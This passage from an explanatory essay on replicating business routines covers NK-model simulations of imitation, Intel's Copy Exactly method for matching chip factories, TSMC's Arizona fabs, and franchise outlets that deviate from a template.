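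Revenue per call rose by 24 percent in the meetings group and by 13 percent in the incentives group. Adding prizes to the meetings made little difference. Twenty weeks after the experiment ended, agents who had held meetings, with or without prizes, were still selling 18 to 21 percent more than the control groups, while agents who had only had prizes had fallen back to the control groups' level. The version of *Workplace Knowledge Flows* published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* gives a more cautious figure for the gain from meetings, over 15 percent, but shows the same pattern.

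The prizes apparently made people work harder for a month, while the meetings taught them something. The worksheets are evidence of this learning, since most contained specific advice, such as how to pitch a bundle of products or what to do when a customer had trouble with a credit check. Weak sellers paired with strong ones gained the most.

These results count against the idea that experts hoard what they know. Agents' commission depended partly on how they ranked against their colleagues, so they had some reason to keep quiet, but they helped as soon as someone asked. Weaker agents already knew who the best sellers were and believed their advice would help. Embarrassment seems to have held them back. One spoke of an "intimidation factor" and said the meetings had given her an excuse to approach one of the company's best sellers. Szulanski's distinction between knowledge and motivation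 has no obvious place for someone who wants to learn and is able to, but is too shy to ask. The closest item in the 1996 survey is a question about whether units lose status by exposing their problems, which was part of the measure of barren organisations.

The prizes were small and lasted only four weeks, so a permanent change in pay might have had a larger effect. A more serious limitation is that these agents sold alone. Over lunch, one agent can pick up a better way to pitch a bundle, whereas a factory's costing system requires many people to change how they work together. Szulanski told companies to choose practices that, like the costing system, depend on many people.

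Constance Helfat, Christian Stadler and Gianmario Verona studied transfers between sites at one of the world's largest oil companies. They followed its drilling units for nine years, as the Tuck School of Business describes in *the nuances of knowledge transfer*. Units benefited when engineers with experience of new drilling technologies moved to them from elsewhere in the company. Units gained the most when they were using a technology for the first time, and less when they already knew it well.

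This can be reconciled with the importance of absorptive capacity, which implies that units learn best when they already know a good deal. The company was moving people, and a unit that lacks the knowledge to absorb a technology can get some of it from an incoming engineer. A unit that already knows the technology has less to gain. However, the engineers had applied for these jobs through the company's internal market, so those who moved may have been more capable or more ambitious than those who stayed.

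## Why can a small copying error do large damage?

A site that gets past these barriers will still make some mistakes when it copies. Suppose the staff of a new outlet have to follow a plan with 335 steps, a number taken from a real franchise, and get each step right 99 percent of the time. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance of a perfect copy is

0.99³³⁵ ≈ 0.03

or about 3 percent. At 99.9 percent accuracy it is about 72 percent. For a 95 percent chance of a perfect copy, the staff could make only about one mistake in every 6,500 steps. Porter (1996), in *What Is Strategy?*, used the same reasoning to explain why rivals struggle to match a company that does many things well. A rival with a 90 percent chance of matching each activity has only a 66 percent chance of matching four.

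Some managers are more careless than others, so real mistakes probably cluster in certain outlets, which makes perfect copies more common. If half of a chain's outlets got every step right and the other half got 98 percent right, the average would still be 99 percent, but at least half the outlets would be perfect copies.

An imperfect copy may also be good enough. At 99 percent accuracy, an outlet makes three or four mistakes on average. If every step contributed equally and separately to the outlet's success, those mistakes would reduce it by about 1 percent. The artillery crews who kept pausing for horses that were no longer there probably lost little by pausing. A few mistakes can do much more damage if they affect a vital step, such as adding yeast to bread, or if the steps depend on one another.

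### A model of interacting choices

To study this dependence, management researchers use the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed to study evolution. A firm makes N choices, each with two options, written 0 and 1. Each choice makes a contribution to the firm's performance, and the size of the contribution depends on that choice and on K others. Performance is the average of the contributions:

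P = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

A manager can judge each choice by itself if K is 0, but if K is at its maximum, N − 1, changing any one choice changes how much every other choice contributes.

Suppose the restaurant owner makes three choices, each of which affects how well the other two work. The food can be fine (1) or plain (0). Guests can all eat a set menu (1) or order what they like (0). They can come at fixed sittings (1) or whenever they like (0). The invented payoffs below could be weekly profits in thousands of dollars.

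| Choices | Restaurant | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | Fine food, set menu, fixed sittings | 10 |
| 110 | Fine food, set menu, guests come at any time | 4 |
| 101 | Fine food, guests order freely, fixed sittings | 5 |
| 011 | Plain food, set menu, fixed sittings | 3 |
| 100 | Fine food, guests order freely and come at any time | 6 |
| 010 | Plain food, set menu, guests come at any time | 2 |
| 001 | Plain food, guests order freely, fixed sittings | 1 |
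| 000 | Plain food, guests order freely and come at any time | 5 |

The first restaurant is 111. Its set menu and fixed sittings work well together because the kitchen can cook one course for everybody at once. Without the set menu, the fixed sittings would bring in forty different orders at the same moment. If the restaurant kept the set menu but dropped the sittings, every table would be at a different course.

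Suppose the second restaurant copies the food but neither the menu nor the sittings, which gives it 100 and a payoff of 6. If its manager tries a set menu, the payoff falls to 4. Switching to fixed sittings or plain food instead lowers it to 5. Each change reduces the payoff, so a manager who changes one thing at a time and keeps only what helps will never get above 6.

A restaurant with only one error has a better chance of reaching a payoff of 10. If it starts at 110, adding fixed sittings raises its payoff from 4 to 10. But dropping the set menu also raises the payoff, to 6, and a manager who happens to try that first will get stuck at 100. The same can happen from 101. From 011, the only improvement is to serve fine food, which raises the payoff to 10.

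The copy with two errors starts out more profitable than any copy with one, so profits are a poor guide to how close a copy is to the original. This could not happen if the choices were independent. Suppose instead that each choice matching the original added 3 to a base payoff of 1. Two errors would reduce the payoff from 10 to 4, and correcting them one at a time, in either order, would raise it to 7 and then to 10.

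Researchers often picture such payoffs as a landscape in which height represents performance. A combination that no single change can improve, such as 100, is a local peak. Local search moves uphill by changing one thing at a time. When K is 0, there is only one peak, and local search always finds it. As K rises, more peaks appear, most of them lower than the best one.

### Rivkin's simulations

Rivkin (2000), in *Imitation of complex strategies*, used a model of this kind to test whether complexity alone could protect a successful firm from imitators. The model leaves out the usual barriers to imitation, such as scarce resources that rivals can't buy. Imitators still fail to catch up when a firm's choices interact strongly. Those that search locally soon get stuck on low peaks, and those that try to copy the leader's whole strategy suffer large losses from small errors. At any given copying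 accuracy, the loss grows with complexity.

In the NK model, each contribution depends on K + 1 choices, so one error changes on average K + 1 of the N contributions. Researchers usually draw the contributions at random, so a changed contribution is likely to be mediocre. With 12 choices and a K of 2, one error removes about a quarter of the original's lead over a firm that made all its choices at random. With a K of 10, it removes about eleven-twelfths, and a copy with eleven of its twelve choices right does hardly better than chance.

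An imitator can't avoid this by calculating the best strategy for itself. Rivkin shows that the problem is computationally intractable, meaning roughly that no known method is guaranteed to solve it in a reasonable time when there are many choices. A plan with 335 yes-or-no choices has about 7 × 10¹⁰⁰ possible combinations. Rivkin suggests that this is why some strategies stay profitable even when they are fully public and competitors have adopted many of their important ingredients.

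A firm copying its own routine should make fewer errors than an imitator because it has the template. In *Reproducing Knowledge*, Rivkin (2001) simulated both and found that this advantage matters most when a strategy is moderately complex, and little when it is very simple or very complex.

To see how this happens in the NK model, suppose the owner copies one of 12 choices wrong and the imitator copies three wrong. The table gives the average share of the original's contributions that each copy keeps before any local search.

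| K | Owner, one error | Imitator, three errors | Owner's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 75% | 17 points |
| 2 | 75% | 38% | 37 points |
| 5 | 50% | 9% | 41 points |
| 10 | 8% | 0% | 8 points |

In the top row, even the 17-point gap soon disappears, because the imitator can find and fix each error separately. In the bottom row, the owner's single error does nearly as much damage as the imitator's three. The owner's advantage is largest between these extremes, at a level of complexity that depends on how much better its information is than the imitator's. Rivkin also found this in the simulations.

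Sorenson, Rivkin and Fleming (2006), in *Complexity, networks and knowledge flow*, looked for the same pattern in patents. They compared how often an invention was cited by later patents from inside and outside the inventor's firm, from nearby and far away, and from the same and other fields of technology. In all three comparisons, the gap was greatest for inventions of intermediate complexity. This fits the theory, but the evidence is indirect, because citing a patent is very different from reproducing a routine and patent examiners add some of the citations.

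### When an imperfect copy does better

All of this assumes that the original is worth copying exactly. Suppose the first restaurant had been 100, with a payoff of 6, and nobody had discovered 111. A perfect copy would also earn 6 and be stuck there. A copy that introduced a set menu by mistake would start at 4, but if its manager then compared every possible change and picked the best, it would add fixed sittings and reach 10. A copy that served plain food by mistake would suffer no lasting harm, because the best correction would return it to 100.

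Posen, Lee and Yi (2013), in *The power of imperfect imitation*, simulated firms that can copy the market leader only imperfectly. These firms could do better than they would have as perfect imitators, and occasionally one overtook the leader.

*How Much to Copy?* (Csaszar and Siggelkow, 2010) gives a more detailed account of when partial copying helps. It simulates five firms, each making 12 choices. In each period, a firm compares all 12 possible single changes and makes the best one. When no change helps, it copies a fixed number of randomly picked practices from whichever firm is doing best, then goes back to making single changes. Csaszar and Siggelkow recorded performance after 10 and 100 periods and averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

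When K was 10 and all the firms faced the same landscape, copying three practices left a firm worse off after 10 periods than copying none. A firm that copies one or two unsuitable practices can usually undo the damage. After copying three or four, it is unlikely to reverse the change, and the new practices don't fit the old ones. Larger sets work better because they include many of the practices that depend on one another. The best number to copy was 10 out of 12, since local search could recreate the missing two or find something better.

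After 100 periods the order had reversed, and firms that copied an intermediate number of practices did best. This moved them off mediocre peaks and made them try many more combinations, while a firm that copied all 12 practices from a leader at a peak stopped there.

Continental Airlines may be a real example of the short-run problem. As Porter tells it, Continental tried to match the low-cost carrier Southwest on some routes with a service called Continental Lite. It dropped meals and first class, cut fares and shortened time at the gate. But Continental remained a full-service airline on other routes, and it kept its mixed fleet, seat assignments and baggage checking. Flights ran late, many passengers complained, and the service lost hundreds of millions of dollars. However, Continental was trying to run two kinds of airline at once, which might have caused trouble even if it had copied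 Southwest more completely.

Copying is also riskier between firms that differ. When Csaszar and Siggelkow's firms shared only four of their 12 contribution functions, copying nothing was best in the short run. *When mimicry leads to divergence*, a study of professional video-game teams, found that teams were less likely to copy a rival's practice if it was closely linked to other parts of the rival's strategy and their own strategy had no similar links. *A contingency perspective on imitation strategies* (Posen, Yi and Lee, 2020) found that firms facing varied conditions did better by combining practices common to several leading firms than by copying part of what the single best firm did.

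These results are weaker evidence against exact replication than they might seem. A chain opening an outlet in a town much like the last one usually needs it to make money soon. In Csaszar and Siggelkow's model, a firm should copy nearly everything when the settings are similar and time is short. They also note that if the leader has already found the best combination of practices, no firm can do better than to copy it completely. Imperfect copying helps when the original is mediocre and there is plenty of time to search. The model also leaves out cases where a firm tries to copy a practice and gets it wrong, because each firm correctly copies the practices it selects and keeps its old ones for the rest.

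Errors can sometimes lead to improvements, but they still make the results less predictable. Two restaurants could both start at 110, with the same error, and end up at 10 and 6 because their managers tried different things first. Posen and Martignoni (2018) make a related argument in *Revisiting the imitation assumption*, that imitation can widen performance differences between firms. A firm that copies incompletely has to fill the gaps from its own experience, and firms may fill them differently. The same process could produce some of the variation between sites of a single firm, even if they all started from one template.

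### What the models leave out

Nobody knows the value of K for a restaurant or a factory. The simulations show that interaction can make a small error do large damage, but not how much damage it would do in a particular business. Averages over a thousand random landscapes are also of little use for predicting what will happen to a single firm.

Real routines differ from random landscapes in ways that probably make copying safer. Designers often group tasks into modules that affect one another only slightly, so an error in one does little harm to the rest. A firm can also copy a module by itself. Csaszar and Siggelkow suggest that the US government service that flies prisoners around the country could probably adopt American Airlines' engine maintenance practices, even though the two organisations have little else in common. Managers may also have some idea of which practices go together.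 In the model, they have no such knowledge and can make only one change at a time after copying.

In other respects the models make firms' problems easier than they really are. Managers in Csaszar and Siggelkow's simulation can measure exactly what each possible change would do, whereas a real restaurant might need months to tell whether fixed sittings had helped, and by then the season would have changed. The simulated firms also survive however badly they do. A real restaurant whose mistake reduced its payoff from 6 to 4 might close before its manager discovered the combination worth 10. Tastes, prices and competitors also stay the same during a run, so a good combination keeps its payoff.

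The most important omission from Rivkin's model, for replication, is that firms can correct errors after copying. In the model, firms copy once and then rely on local search, and the owner's advantage is a better chance of getting each choice right the first time. A real owner can keep going back to the template, as Intel's engineers do when a new chip factory has problems. The owner of the restaurant stuck at 100 can visit the first restaurant, notice both differences and change the menu and the sittings together. Changing them one at a time also works, but the owner has to continue after the first correction lowers profits, which takes more confidence in the template than in the latest accounts.

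Checking can greatly improve the odds of a perfect copy. If staff get 99 percent of 335 steps right and an inspector then finds and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, accuracy rises to 99.9 percent per step, and the chance of a perfect copy rises from 3 percent to 72 percent. A second, equally good inspection would raise it to 97 percent if it missed different mistakes from the first. But two inspectors with the same checklist tend to miss the same things, particularly where the original depends on tacit knowledge missing from the list.

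## How does Intel copy a chip factory?

Around 1990 Intel, the American chip maker, began to copy its factories down to the number of bends in a pipe and to keep checking the copies against the original. It calls this method Copy Exactly. Chip factories, or fabs, are hard to replicate because they make chips in hundreds of steps, many of which affect one another. These steps add layers and etch patterns on thin silicon discs called wafers. The main measure of success is yield, the percentage of chips that work. A wafer costs about the same to process whether 40 or 80 percent of its chips work, so doubling the yield roughly halves the cost of a working chip.

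### A weak manufacturer

Intel was not always good at manufacturing. *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer, 2019) describes how the company made money in the 1970s by inventing chips nobody else could make, selling them at high prices, and moving on once competitors had copied them. Its yields were routinely between 10 and 20 percent, and its equipment ran only about a fifth of the time.

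Japanese firms then learned to make similar chips better and more cheaply. The manager of Intel's Tokyo sales office kept reporting that Japanese yields were higher, but the head of component production later recalled, "Nobody believed him, including me." Intel engineers who visited Japanese plants from late 1983 found yields of around 90 percent. Intel's average had reached only about 50 percent by mid-1984, after several years of effort. That autumn Japanese firms started a price war in EPROMs, a type of memory chip and Intel's most profitable product. Prices fell by 90 percent in nine months, and in 1986 Intel lost $200 million.

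Craig Barrett, who took charge of Intel's manufacturing in 1985, closed eight factories, laid off nearly 5,000 workers and took plant managers to Japan to see how their competitors worked. In a talk at Stanford University (*Copy Exactly*, Stanford eCorner, 2009), Barrett recalled that Intel had six large factories that nominally ran the same technology but used different equipment and recipes. Each plant manager had complete control, and moving a product from one plant to another was almost impossible. Barrett told 21 senior manufacturing executives that all the factories would now work the same way, and when one asked whether they could vote on it, he said they could, but that he had 22 votes.

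### Each factory learned alone

Intel named its manufacturing generations after the size of the smallest features on a chip, in microns (thousandths of a millimetre). In the 1.5-micron generation, a small group of experts moved each new process from the development laboratory to a factory, with few rules. Because Intel had to retest the product after a move anyway, engineers also brought in newer machines, different suppliers and better recipes (the settings for each step). Factories that already made other chips altered the process to suit their existing methods.

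This worked while there were few variables, but it caused more trouble as chips became more complicated. In the 1-micron generation, the first factory to receive the process was new and roughly matched the development line. The second and third were existing factories that changed a lot, and special teams spent several months raising their yields. By then the first factory had improved further. Each factory was learning the same lessons independently. In the 0.8-micron generation, a reliability problem delayed the start-up of a new factory by three months, and its yields took about a year to match the original's.

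When Intel moved a process out of its development factory, yields fell from their high starting level, then eventually climbed back to match or exceed it. Engineers called this pattern the "Intel U", according to *Evaluation of Continuous Batch Processing for Vertical Diffusion Furnaces* (Fong, 1998), a master's thesis that Intel sponsored. A process lasted two to two and a half years before a newer one replaced it, so a factory that took a year to recover had used up 40 to 50 percent of that time.

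Under the old approach, a factory could choose its own machines and methods as long as its output matched a list of electrical and physical measurements. Gasser (1998) concluded from the 1-micron generation, in the Intel paper *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, that uncontrolled innovation by engineers could limit output during a transfer. Most of the changes probably looked sensible individually, but when parts interact, a change that improves one step can damage another. By the sub-micron generations, even the air pressure and the temperature of the rinse water affected the results. In one case, the length of a hose that cooled an electrode had a catastrophic effect, though few engineers would have thought to put it on a list of things to match.

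### Copy everything that might matter

Intel first needed a factory worth copying. It had previously developed new processes on its production lines, where development and production engineers competed for the same machines. When demand was high, the development engineers got too little time and handed over processes that weren't ready. As Lécuyer describes, Intel then turned a closed memory-chip factory in Oregon into a development site that also made prototypes on a large scale. Engineers there kept working on a process until its yields were high. This gave the other factories a working template and separated the exploration that Winter and Szulanski describe from the copying that followed.

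Copy Exactly requires engineers to copy "everything which might affect the process, or how it is run", down to the finest detail. Intel allows an exception if an exact copy is physically impossible, for example because the mains voltage is different in Europe, or if a change would bring an overwhelming competitive benefit. Because the rule says "might", engineers don't have to show that a detail matters before they copy it, and anyone who wants to leave it out has to justify doing so.

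Engineers looked for loopholes. One question on a list Intel prepared for them was whether they could use a different pump, with fewer bends in the vacuum line, if they kept the pressure the same. Intel's answer was no, because the two pumps might give the same result under ideal conditions but could behave differently while starting up, in different weather or as they aged.

Fong's reasoning for the rule is that identical systems with identical inputs will produce identical outputs. Different systems with different inputs may also produce matching outputs, but this becomes less likely as the number of inputs, outputs and interactions grows. The first claim is Nelson and Winter's near-tautology. They saw building the second plant as the hard part, and Intel's method is an attempt to do it.

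### Matching at four levels

Intel used to accept a transfer if the final product matched. Copy Exactly requires a match at four levels, and engineers work through them in order:

| Level | What engineers compare |
|---|---|
| Physical inputs | Gas flows, temperatures, pressures, electrical power, pipe diameters, circuit boards, software |
| Output of each step | Thickness, electrical resistance and composition of the layers |
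| Test structures | Small capacitors and winding metal lines that several steps produce together |
| Product | Characteristics of the chips themselves |

At each level, Intel runs formal statistical tests comparing the copy with the original factory, and goes on to the next level only if the copy passes. If it fails, Intel has to find the cause. If it can't, it goes back through the earlier levels to look for an overlooked input.

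They must not compensate for a difference by adjusting something else. Suppose a layer comes out too thin because too little gas is reaching the wafer. Running the step for longer would make the layer thick enough, but it would also keep the wafer at a high temperature for longer, which could alter the layers underneath in ways that nobody measures until the chips fail.

This method follows the template much more strictly than the restaurant owner does by occasionally visiting the first restaurant. It also catches errors earlier. If engineers tested only finished chips, they would have to search hundreds of steps for the cause of a low yield, whereas a mismatch in one layer points to the step that made that layer.

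### Keeping the copies the same

The original factory keeps improving while others copy it, so a perfect copy would soon be out of date. Intel therefore puts the process under change control before the transfer begins. Engineers at any site can propose an improvement, but the development and production lines must all introduce it within a week of each other or on an agreed schedule. Suppliers must introduce improved equipment or materials at the development site first.

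Intel also treats the first machine of each type in a receiving factory as a change that needs approval. Engineers inspect it and fill in an equipment difference form, which lists how it differs from the original, what could go wrong as a result and how they will correct it. Managers review the form. Teams from development and production audit both lines together during the transfer and for some time afterwards, and they write a plan to remove every difference they find. The factories also share a single set of manuals and specifications, so their documents can't diverge.

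By the late 1990s, three groups reviewed changes every week. One consisted of engineers from each factory who worked on the same type of equipment. A second checked the effects on reliability and yield, and the third, a change control board, gave final approval. Fong says the groups considered more than 75 papers a week.

Fong followed one small proposal through this system. Some furnaces had a rack where the next batch of wafers could wait while the current batch was processing, and engineers wanted to use it to reduce idle time. Those at the development factory wanted the furnace to start the next batch immediately. Engineers at other factories preferred to wait until someone had measured the previous batch, because a fault could otherwise ruin two batches. Intel adopted the version that waited for the measurement.

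A member of the change board then asked for evidence that wafers didn't collect more dust in the rack. Intel had used the racks for two generations, but the engineers could find no data, so they ran an experiment and found no significant difference. Someone else wondered whether heat from the furnace might cause oxide to grow on the waiting wafers. A second experiment, on 25 wafers, showed no growth. The board approved the proposal only after both experiments, at a meeting that allowed five minutes for each paper. Fong suspected that an earlier paper might already have answered the question about dust. Finding it would have saved a week, but engineers had no easy way to search the archive.

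From the 0.35-micron generation, Intel extended the method to almost every aspect of its factories. Barrett said in 2009 that they even had the same paint and floor tiles, and compared them to McDonald's, where the fries taste the same everywhere. This seems to go beyond the original rule, since Intel had earlier advised against spending time and money on matching things that don't affect the process. But the cooling hose shows that it can be hard to tell which things those are.

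### What Intel gained

Intel first used the full method for the 0.5-micron generation. Two new factories started up in record time with the same yields as the development line, and all three then improved together. By the 0.25-micron generation, new factories routinely matched the original's yield from the first trial wafer. Intel was confident enough to begin making chips for sale immediately.

The method also made problems easier to solve. During the 0.5-micron transfer, engineers found a subtle fault in the fine metal lines that connect the parts of a chip. Because so little differed between the factories, they only had to review the exceptions they had allowed and look for copying mistakes. They found two possible causes, and within a week a simple experiment showed that the fault came from a typing error made when entering a recipe. Intel thought the search would have taken many weeks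 under the old approach.

Engineers need 2² = 4 trials to test every combination of two suspected differences, and 2²⁰, or about a million, to test every combination of 20. Well-designed experiments need far fewer trials, but the number still grows quickly with the number of differences. So even a firm that can't prevent copying errors has a good reason to remove harmless differences, because each one is another possible explanation when something goes wrong.

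Intel could also move products between factories to use spare capacity, and customers required fewer tests before accepting chips from a new site. Lécuyer adds that matching factories strengthened Intel's position when it refused to license its microprocessors to other manufacturers. Customers had wanted a second supplier in case the first one failed, and Intel could now offer them several of its own factories instead.

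All the evidence on yields comes from Intel, which compared its own transfers before and after it introduced the method, without a control group of factories that received the same process in the old way. Lécuyer reports that average yields rose from roughly 50 percent in 1985 to more than 80 percent in 1992, and that the share of time equipment was running rose from 20 to 60 percent. But in those years Intel also closed its least productive plants, cleaned up its production lines, automated them and trained its engineers in statistics.

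It is also unclear when Copy Exactly began. Lécuyer dates it to the late 1980s, but Intel's engineers were still writing their plan for the first 0.5-micron factory in February 1992. If the full method began only then, most of the improvement since 1985 came before it. Japanese factories had also achieved high yields even though each ran its own process, so a firm doesn't need identical factories to make good chips.

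The better evidence for Copy Exactly is that the gap between the original factory and its copies almost disappeared. Cleaner factories and better-trained staff should raise yields everywhere, but they don't obviously explain why a new factory would match an old one from the first wafer. Part of the explanation may instead be that Intel was now transferring finished processes. A process that works reliably in Oregon is probably easier to reproduce in Ireland or New Mexico, no matter how strictly the staff copy it.

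### What the method costs

Engineers disliked having to copy. Universities treat copying as cheating, and employers usually reward engineers for improvements, but Intel now judged them on how accurately they reproduced someone else's work. Lécuyer reports that some were so angry they resigned. Opposition faded as yields improved, although Barrett said in 2009 that the method still drove many employees nuts because they wanted to adjust the settings at their own sites. Intel tried to make copying respectable by telling production engineers that the fastest and most accurate replication would count as the best work. Once a new line was running well, they could take the lead in improving it.

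Intel also warned against using Copy Exactly to develop new technology, because strict discipline would stifle the creativity that development needs. Even in mass production, it thought factories should stay matched but not necessarily identical at every moment. One site could test a new approach, and the others could adopt it if it worked.

Shang-Yi Chiang, who led research and development at TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, thought Copy Exactly made Intel slow to adopt better machines. In an interview reproduced in Nenni's *How TSMC Beat Intel*, he says that the method lowers risk, but that if more efficient equipment comes out a year after a transfer, TSMC adopts it and Intel doesn't, so TSMC's costs fall below Intel's. He thought Intel could afford the higher costs because it could sell a wafer of its processors for $20,000, while TSMC got only $4,000 for one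 of its wafers.

Chiang was describing a competitor, and the prices sound like round numbers. He also credits Intel with taking more risks than TSMC on new technology and being first to adopt several major advances in transistor design. So the method doesn't seem to have stopped Intel from innovating in development, where it wasn't supposed to apply. Chiang's complaint is about the years after a transfer, when the method blocks some useful changes along with the harmful ones.

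An anonymous commenter on Nenni's page, who claimed to have worked for an Intel supplier, said that in 2015 the supplier was still installing version 10 of control software it had chosen in 2005, although version 21 was available and could do far more. All the factories making the same product would eventually have to switch to the new version together. If the story is true, years of avoiding small changes had left Intel with one large, risky change to make.

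### Does Intel still copy exactly?

Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly Intel applies the method today, but it still seems to develop a process at one site before moving it to others. Intel (2025) planned to begin volume production of 18A, its newest process at the time, in Oregon while a new factory in Arizona got ready. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 Oregon was still the only place where Intel developed its most advanced processes, and that it supplied the early 18A chips while production in Arizona was growing.

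This sequence fits Copy Exactly, but a firm could follow it without matching every pipe. *Intel's Leading-Edge Buildout Showcases What It Takes*, a 2026 note by Moor Insights & Strategy, an analyst firm whose clients include Intel, describes how Intel builds and equips a factory but doesn't mention Copy Exactly. It says nobody can simply copy and paste an advanced fab, because so little of the equipment is standard. That doesn't show that Intel has dropped the method, which always involved months of installation and testing.

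Intel's 18A process had yield problems at first. In July 2026, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) relayed a report that Intel had fixed differences in yield between wafers that were supposed to be the same. By November, yields had reached 70 percent, according to *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026). But testing the copying would require comparing Arizona's yields with Oregon's, and a single figure for the whole process doesn't allow that.

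### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC is a more recent example of a firm trying to reproduce a fab far from home. Its first attempt in the United States was WaferTech, a joint venture it set up in the state of Washington in 1996, expecting costs to be similar to those in Taiwan. Patel, Lee and Koch (2025), in *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, report that nearly every cost was higher than expected and that operations took four years to stabilize. Even then, profit margins on identical products were 20 to 25 percent lower than in Taiwan.

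TSMC's Arizona project, announced in 2020, also started badly. Fortune (2024) reported that the company couldn't find enough skilled workers to install its equipment, and it postponed full production at the first factory from 2024 to 2025. But in October 2024 the head of TSMC Arizona said that early yields were about four percentage points higher than at comparable factories in Taiwan. The City of Phoenix describes the yields as comparable to Taiwan's and says that the factory has been in volume production since late 2024.

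Patel and colleagues give two reasons not to make too much of the four points. Taiwan had been running the process in volume for more than two years, so TSMC had already solved most of its problems before the transfer. Arizona also began mainly with small chips of about 100 square millimetres, while a factory in Taiwan was making some of nearly 800. Larger chips have lower yields because each one is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, the share of chips of area A that have none is

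yield = e^(−D × A)

With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, this gives about 90 percent for the small chips and 45 percent for the large ones. The defect rate is illustrative, but the example shows that a different product mix could easily account for a four-point gap, and could even hide worse performance in Arizona.

Still, TSMC apparently came close to its Taiwanese yields on another continent, without following Copy Exactly as Chiang describes it. Like Intel, it transferred a mature process from a working factory. It also relied heavily on people who had done the job before, which Nelson and Winter would have expected to help. Three of the five main construction companies came from Taiwan, and in late 2025 the factory still depended largely on TSMC's engineers and suppliers in Asia.

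TSMC had a harder time reproducing its surroundings in Arizona. In Taiwan, it can get almost anything it needs from a supplier within an hour, but many of its suppliers have no plant in Arizona, where building permits also take about twice as long. TSMC runs its own gas systems in Taiwan but hired another company, Linde, to supply gas in Arizona. According to Patel and colleagues, an outage at Linde's plant sent impure gas into the factory, which had to scrap wafers worth millions of dollars. Quarterly profit at the Arizona operation fell from about $140 million to $1.4 million around the same time. The outage may not explain all of the fall, and TSMC's own gas systems could fail too, but gas is one of the inputs that Intel's engineers would have had to match.

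TSMC's first Arizona factory was increasing production and contributing to profits by July 2026, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. The second was due to start production in 2026, but TSMC later delayed this to 2027 or 2028. In January 2026 it settled on the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). TSMC broke ground on a fifth factory on 4 December, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

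## Do franchises do better by copying exactly or by adapting?

A franchise chain, or franchisor, sells people the right to run an outlet under its name and with its methods. The buyers, called franchisees, own their outlets and pay the chain a joining fee and then regular royalties. Many eventually want to change something because they think they know their town better than headquarters does.

Many managers believe that outlets benefit from local changes, and they may be right. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success* gives the example of a Western company selling shampoo in India, which should shrink its packages so that customers can buy a little at a time for a low price. Winter and Szulanski instead advise beginning with an exact copy of a working outlet. Intel follows a similar rule in its factories, but customers may differ between Ireland and Oregon in ways that silicon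 wafers don't.

### A chain of business-service shops

Sidney Winter, Gabriel Szulanski, Dimo Ringov and Robert Jensen ran what they call the first large study of whether franchises do better by copying exactly or by adapting. They presented it at a conference in 2007 and published a journal version in 2012, *Reproducing Knowledge*, which has the same main title as Rivkin's paper on simulated copying. They followed nearly 2,500 American outlets of a chain that sold business services, office supplies and photocopying, mostly to small offices and people working from home. All the outlets opened between 1991 and 2001, and 111 closed during that time.

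The chain recommended 12 standard products and specified how much each should contribute to sales. The first on the list was supposed to bring in 36 percent of an outlet's revenue and the twelfth 2 percent, according to *How to Replicate Success*, a summary by MIT's Industrial Liaison Program. The chain trained new owners to reproduce this mix because it had worked at the original location and at others. The researchers had each outlet's revenue by product type, so they could measure how far its mix was from the recommended one.

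The further an outlet's product mix was from the recommended one, the more likely the outlet was to close. Outlets that earned more of their revenue from products that weren't on the list were also more likely to close, regardless of the rest of their mix. These results control for the outlet's size, past growth, changes of owner and nearby competitors.

Even so, only about 4.5 percent of the outlets closed. If half of the outlets had deviated, and deviating had doubled the risk, about 6 percent of the deviating outlets would have closed, compared with about 3 percent of the others. Most owners who ignored the recommended mix stayed in business, at least until the study ended. Many outlets had opened only a few years earlier, so they had little time to fail.

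The proposed explanation is that an owner who sells different products or adds a new service may also hire different people and train them differently, unknowingly disrupting routines that made the outlet work. Rivkin simulated this kind of interaction. But the researchers had data on sales, not on hiring or training, so the explanation is a reasonable guess.

### Did deviating cause the closures?

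An owner whose shop is losing money has a strong reason to try selling something else, so outlets with unusual products could close more often even if the products did no harm. Controlling for past growth helps, because it compares outlets whose sales had been growing at similar rates. But it doesn't fully solve the problem, since an owner may see trouble coming before it shows up in the accounts, for example when a big customer announces a move.

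An outlet's sales mix can also change without the owner doing anything. Suppose a shop takes in $30,000 a month, of which $1,500, or 5 percent, comes from products that aren't on the list. If a rival opens next door and halves the shop's sales of standard products, its total falls to $15,750, and the same $1,500 is now 9.5 percent. The shop will look less faithful to the template and be more likely to close, although it is run as before. The mix also depends partly on customers. A shop in a district with few offices will sell fewer photocopies, and it may fail because of its location. The study's controls for the local market should account for some of these cases but probably not all.

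Some deviation isn't adaptation. *Dual Demands, Attention, and Organizational Learning*, the recent study of how opening new outlets affects existing ones, seems to use data from the same chain. It covers 2,444 outlets of a business-services franchise that opened in the 1990s. It lists 13 required products instead of 12, so the two studies may define the standard set differently. The contract required every outlet to offer all 13, but the chain could rarely enforce this in court. Its best threat was not to renew the contract, which ran for ten years. The average outlet was missing about one of the 13 products at any given time.

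Even among the more than 2,000 of these outlets that had offered the full set at some point, products went missing more often when the area office was busy opening new outlets. A separate analysis of all the outlets found that this effect was stronger when the new outlets were far from the existing ones. This suggests that owners sometimes let a product lapse because nobody was checking, not because they had studied the local market and decided to drop it. If careless owners let products lapse and also run their shops badly in other ways, outlets that deviate will fail more often even if the missing products do little harm.

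It is unclear how much the area offices' workload contributed. In the main estimate, ten more openings in an area in one month were associated with only about one extra missing product for every 20 existing outlets. A second method, meant to isolate cause and effect, gave a figure about 17 times as large. But it relied on months when the rest of the chain was growing quickly, and headquarters was probably busier then too, so the larger figure isn't necessarily more accurate.

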